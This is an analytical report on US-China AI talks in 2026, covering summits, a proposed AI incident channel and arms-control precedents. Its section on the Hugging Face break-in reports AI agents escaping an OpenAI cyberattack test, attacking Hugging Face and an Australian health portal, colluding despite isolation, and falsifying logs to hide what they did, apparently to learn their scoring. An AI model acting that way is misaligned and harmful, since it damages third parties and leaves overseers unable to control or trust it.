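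Verification methods have often taken even longer to develop. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring the comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996. The inspection procedures for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work because the weapons have changed little. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their methods.

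Governments can move quickly when the preparation is done, as in 1963, when ten days of talks produced a treaty. Daley recommends that American and Chinese experts begin short rounds of testing before their governments negotiate, in unofficial exercises if necessary. Plan A would leave time for this, since the two countries would reach agreement in 2029, six years before the pause. But the pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could require monitors to detect cheating faster each year, or let both countries resume development sooner.

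## Have the AI incidents of 2026 brought the two governments closer to agreement?

AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about such incidents. The two governments had already agreed in May to talk about AI, two months before the worst attack. The attack therefore did not start the talks, though it probably influenced what they covered. By early December neither government had published a limit on its own AI as a result.

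### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Some of them got out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. According to a Reuters report carried by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to hide what they had done. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test scored them.

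The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have spent that week looking for a human attacker. Washington could not have explained the attack, because OpenAI didn't yet know what had happened.

Another incident did cross a border. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. But Australia is an American ally, and neither incident is known to have harmed China.

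The political scientist Erica Lonergan writes in War on the Rocks (2026) that a false military intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China that spring, during the American operation against Iran. She gives the episode one sentence and does not say who received the report, what it contained or how anyone discovered the mistake. Without those details, the claim is unconfirmed and a poor basis for comparison with the Cuban Missile Crisis. It is easier to believe the more general danger that a model used for early warning could report a threat that does not exist. Lonergan also cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises.

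### How the governments responded

The US government had begun to act before July because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), describes the announcement of Mythos on 7 April as the turning point for restarting talks with China. Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their software, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. It later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits the newest Mythos model to approved American users.

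The American response since the Hugging Face attack has relied on the companies' cooperation. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that the six companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to deadlines. By 31 December, each must hire an outside auditor and explain how it will stop its models from getting into other systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for these controls are due a month later. These requirements address the failure at OpenAI quite directly, but the accord still has no legal force.

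The incidents' effect on China's position is harder to judge. After the September summit, the Chinese government said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control. But it had been saying much the same since October 2023, so these statements are weak evidence that the attack changed its position.

### From Geneva to Washington

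The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted from the risks of AI into politics and trade.

That November, Biden and Xi made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. Each thought it sensible for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it. If they are right, the two governments agreed about a danger, but we can learn little from the statement about whether either would give up something it wanted.

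Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Bessent was then describing joint denial, the kind of cooperation that produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

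By September the Americans were instead asking for a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. US officials proposed this in New York, where Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations. At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and establish a channel for AI incidents.

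*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's new name for it. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

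### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

These are two different rules. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might require a person only to approve the operation as a whole. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the US government has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. Either rule would go further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

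The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentioned no limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding Bessent described.

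An unwritten understanding can still restrain two rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated each other's spy satellites for years before the ABM Treaty protected them. But each could tell whether the other was attacking its satellites. Neither the United States nor China can tell from outside whether the other's officers considered a computer's recommendation or simply pressed a button. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that neither government has said how the agreement would work.

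Trump's remarks on regulating AI have been mixed. After the trip, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Yet at the Shenzhen summit he had declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He could consistently reject a world regulator and accept a bargain with China alone, but he has not said what that bargain would require of American companies.

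That same week, on the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent saw no contradiction, saying in an interview that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he called Chinese AI models dangerous and said that America's best defence was to stay ahead.

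Bessent has a point, because a promise to keep a human in command would not require either country to slow its research. That is also why such a promise is much easier to make. The chip controls show that talks can continue alongside fierce competition, at least for a while.

### Did the November dialogue happen?

The governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by the end of November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th.

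As of 4 December, there appears to be no public report that the meeting took place. It may have happened quietly, or the governments may have postponed it. Friction over trade has continued. Three US agencies warned American companies about new Chinese regulations, and Beijing accused Washington of double standards (Sky News Arabia, *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January.

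### A hotline that companies would have to trigger

Commentators have compared the incident channel with the hotline of 1963. Both are meant to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but the AI channel has to solve a problem that the hotline did not:

| | The 1963 hotline | The AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it connects | The two heads of government | Not announced |
| What prompts a message | A leader decides there is an emergency | A "serious" incident, which neither government has publicly defined |
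| Who is likely to know first | A government | A company |
| What happens after a message | The leaders decide | Not announced |

In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff it.

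A government may not learn of an AI incident until a company reports it, whereas in 1963 a leader could learn of a crisis from his own officials. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports on. He suggests one trigger could be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

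Triolo's threshold would have covered the Australian breach if the victim had been Chinese, but it might also produce so many messages that officials stopped taking them seriously. Chan's would produce fewer messages, but some might come only after people had been hurt.

A government that received a warning would also have to decide whether to believe it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. An innocent government might struggle to clear itself without showing its rival how the agent worked. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

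The Cold War hotline became more useful with time. Lonergan recounts that the United States used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging notices, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. The AI channel could develop in the same way, but it lacks the clear idea of who would talk to whom that the hotline had from the start.

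### Confidence-building measures

Lonergan argues that the September agreement is not arms control, since it restrains neither country's AI, leaves the balance between them unchanged, and has no provisions for verification or enforcement. She classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which Schelling and Halperin's broad definition of arms control might include.

She thinks actual limits are unlikely for now. The great powers have shown little interest in new treaties since New START expired, and she shares Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about verifying limits on such a widely used technology. Governments are also reluctant to accept any constraint on developing AI because they don't know how much military advantage it will bring.

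Confidence-building measures suit this situation because a government that wants to win the competition can also want to avoid an accidental war. Lonergan's Cold War examples include the 1972 agreement to prevent incidents between American and Soviet ships at sea. Once two rivals agree on what counts as normal behaviour, a departure from it can also serve as a warning.

But voluntary measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. That is a danger for the AI dialogue, since the two governments could keep announcing meetings without deciding who answers messages on the channel.

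### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to consist of technical exchange without bargaining. Experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for specific dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or making errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would then act on what it had learned without waiting for the other. They call this "parallel" action, a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They would leave out chip controls, limits on open models and Chinese access to American systems, because any of these could turn a technical meeting into a trade dispute.

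Others wanted more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, proposed agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo suggested a crisis-management mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that even Triolo's plan was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase.

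MacCarthy and Schonander published this on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. About ten weeks later, the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, which is part of what Triolo had proposed. The agreement is perhaps the best evidence that the incidents brought the governments closer, although nobody can show that the attack caused it. MacCarthy and Schonander were still right about the red lines, which the governments have not announced.

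Parallel action works well for dangers that a country can reduce by acting alone. For example, a better test for whether a model helps terrorists is worth having whatever China does. But parallel action cannot resolve a trust dilemma, in which each government would hold back only if its rival did too.

MacCarthy and Schonander's worry about who attends the talks remains too. Bessent and He, who lead the AI dialogue, also negotiate over trade. That gives the talks senior support, but it also means a quarrel about chips or rare minerals can more easily interrupt them.

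### Chinese views

China has publicly welcomed the talks, calling them an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Well before the recent incidents, it warned in a 2021 position paper, quoted by Lonergan, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that Beijing also judges AI by whether it threatens the Communist Party's rule, a concern Washington does not share.

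Chinese experts differ on how much to expect. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest Trump–Xi meeting of the year but said it would not change America's decision to compete with China. Huang Jing, of Shanghai International Studies University, considers it urgent to manage the risks of military AI because armed forces already use it. He was commenting on a joint Chinese–Dutch statement that called for international rules and supported a UN role, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

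Beijing supports UN involvement, while Trump rejects "globalist" rules. The two governments may therefore find it easier to agree on bilateral measures, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the hotline.

### The scientists' dialogues

Western and Chinese scientists were discussing loss of control of AI before the US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, bring together prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They cited Cold War cooperation between scientists and governments as a precedent. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have also run private talks on AI and national security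 since 2019, and Pugwash has added military AI to its nuclear work.

The ideas from these meetings resemble what the governments later said about human control, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. China announced its own principle of human control in the same month that the International Dialogues first met. The presidents' 2024 statement came after five years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua, but it also fit both governments' existing policies. In a 1962 letter to Kennedy, Khrushchev explicitly took up a proposal from a Pugwash conference, but there is no known equivalent for the AI dialogues.

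Scientists could contribute more by working out details that the governments have left open, such as which kinds of incident deserve a warning and what a company could reveal to show that an attack was accidental without explaining how to build the system that carried it out.
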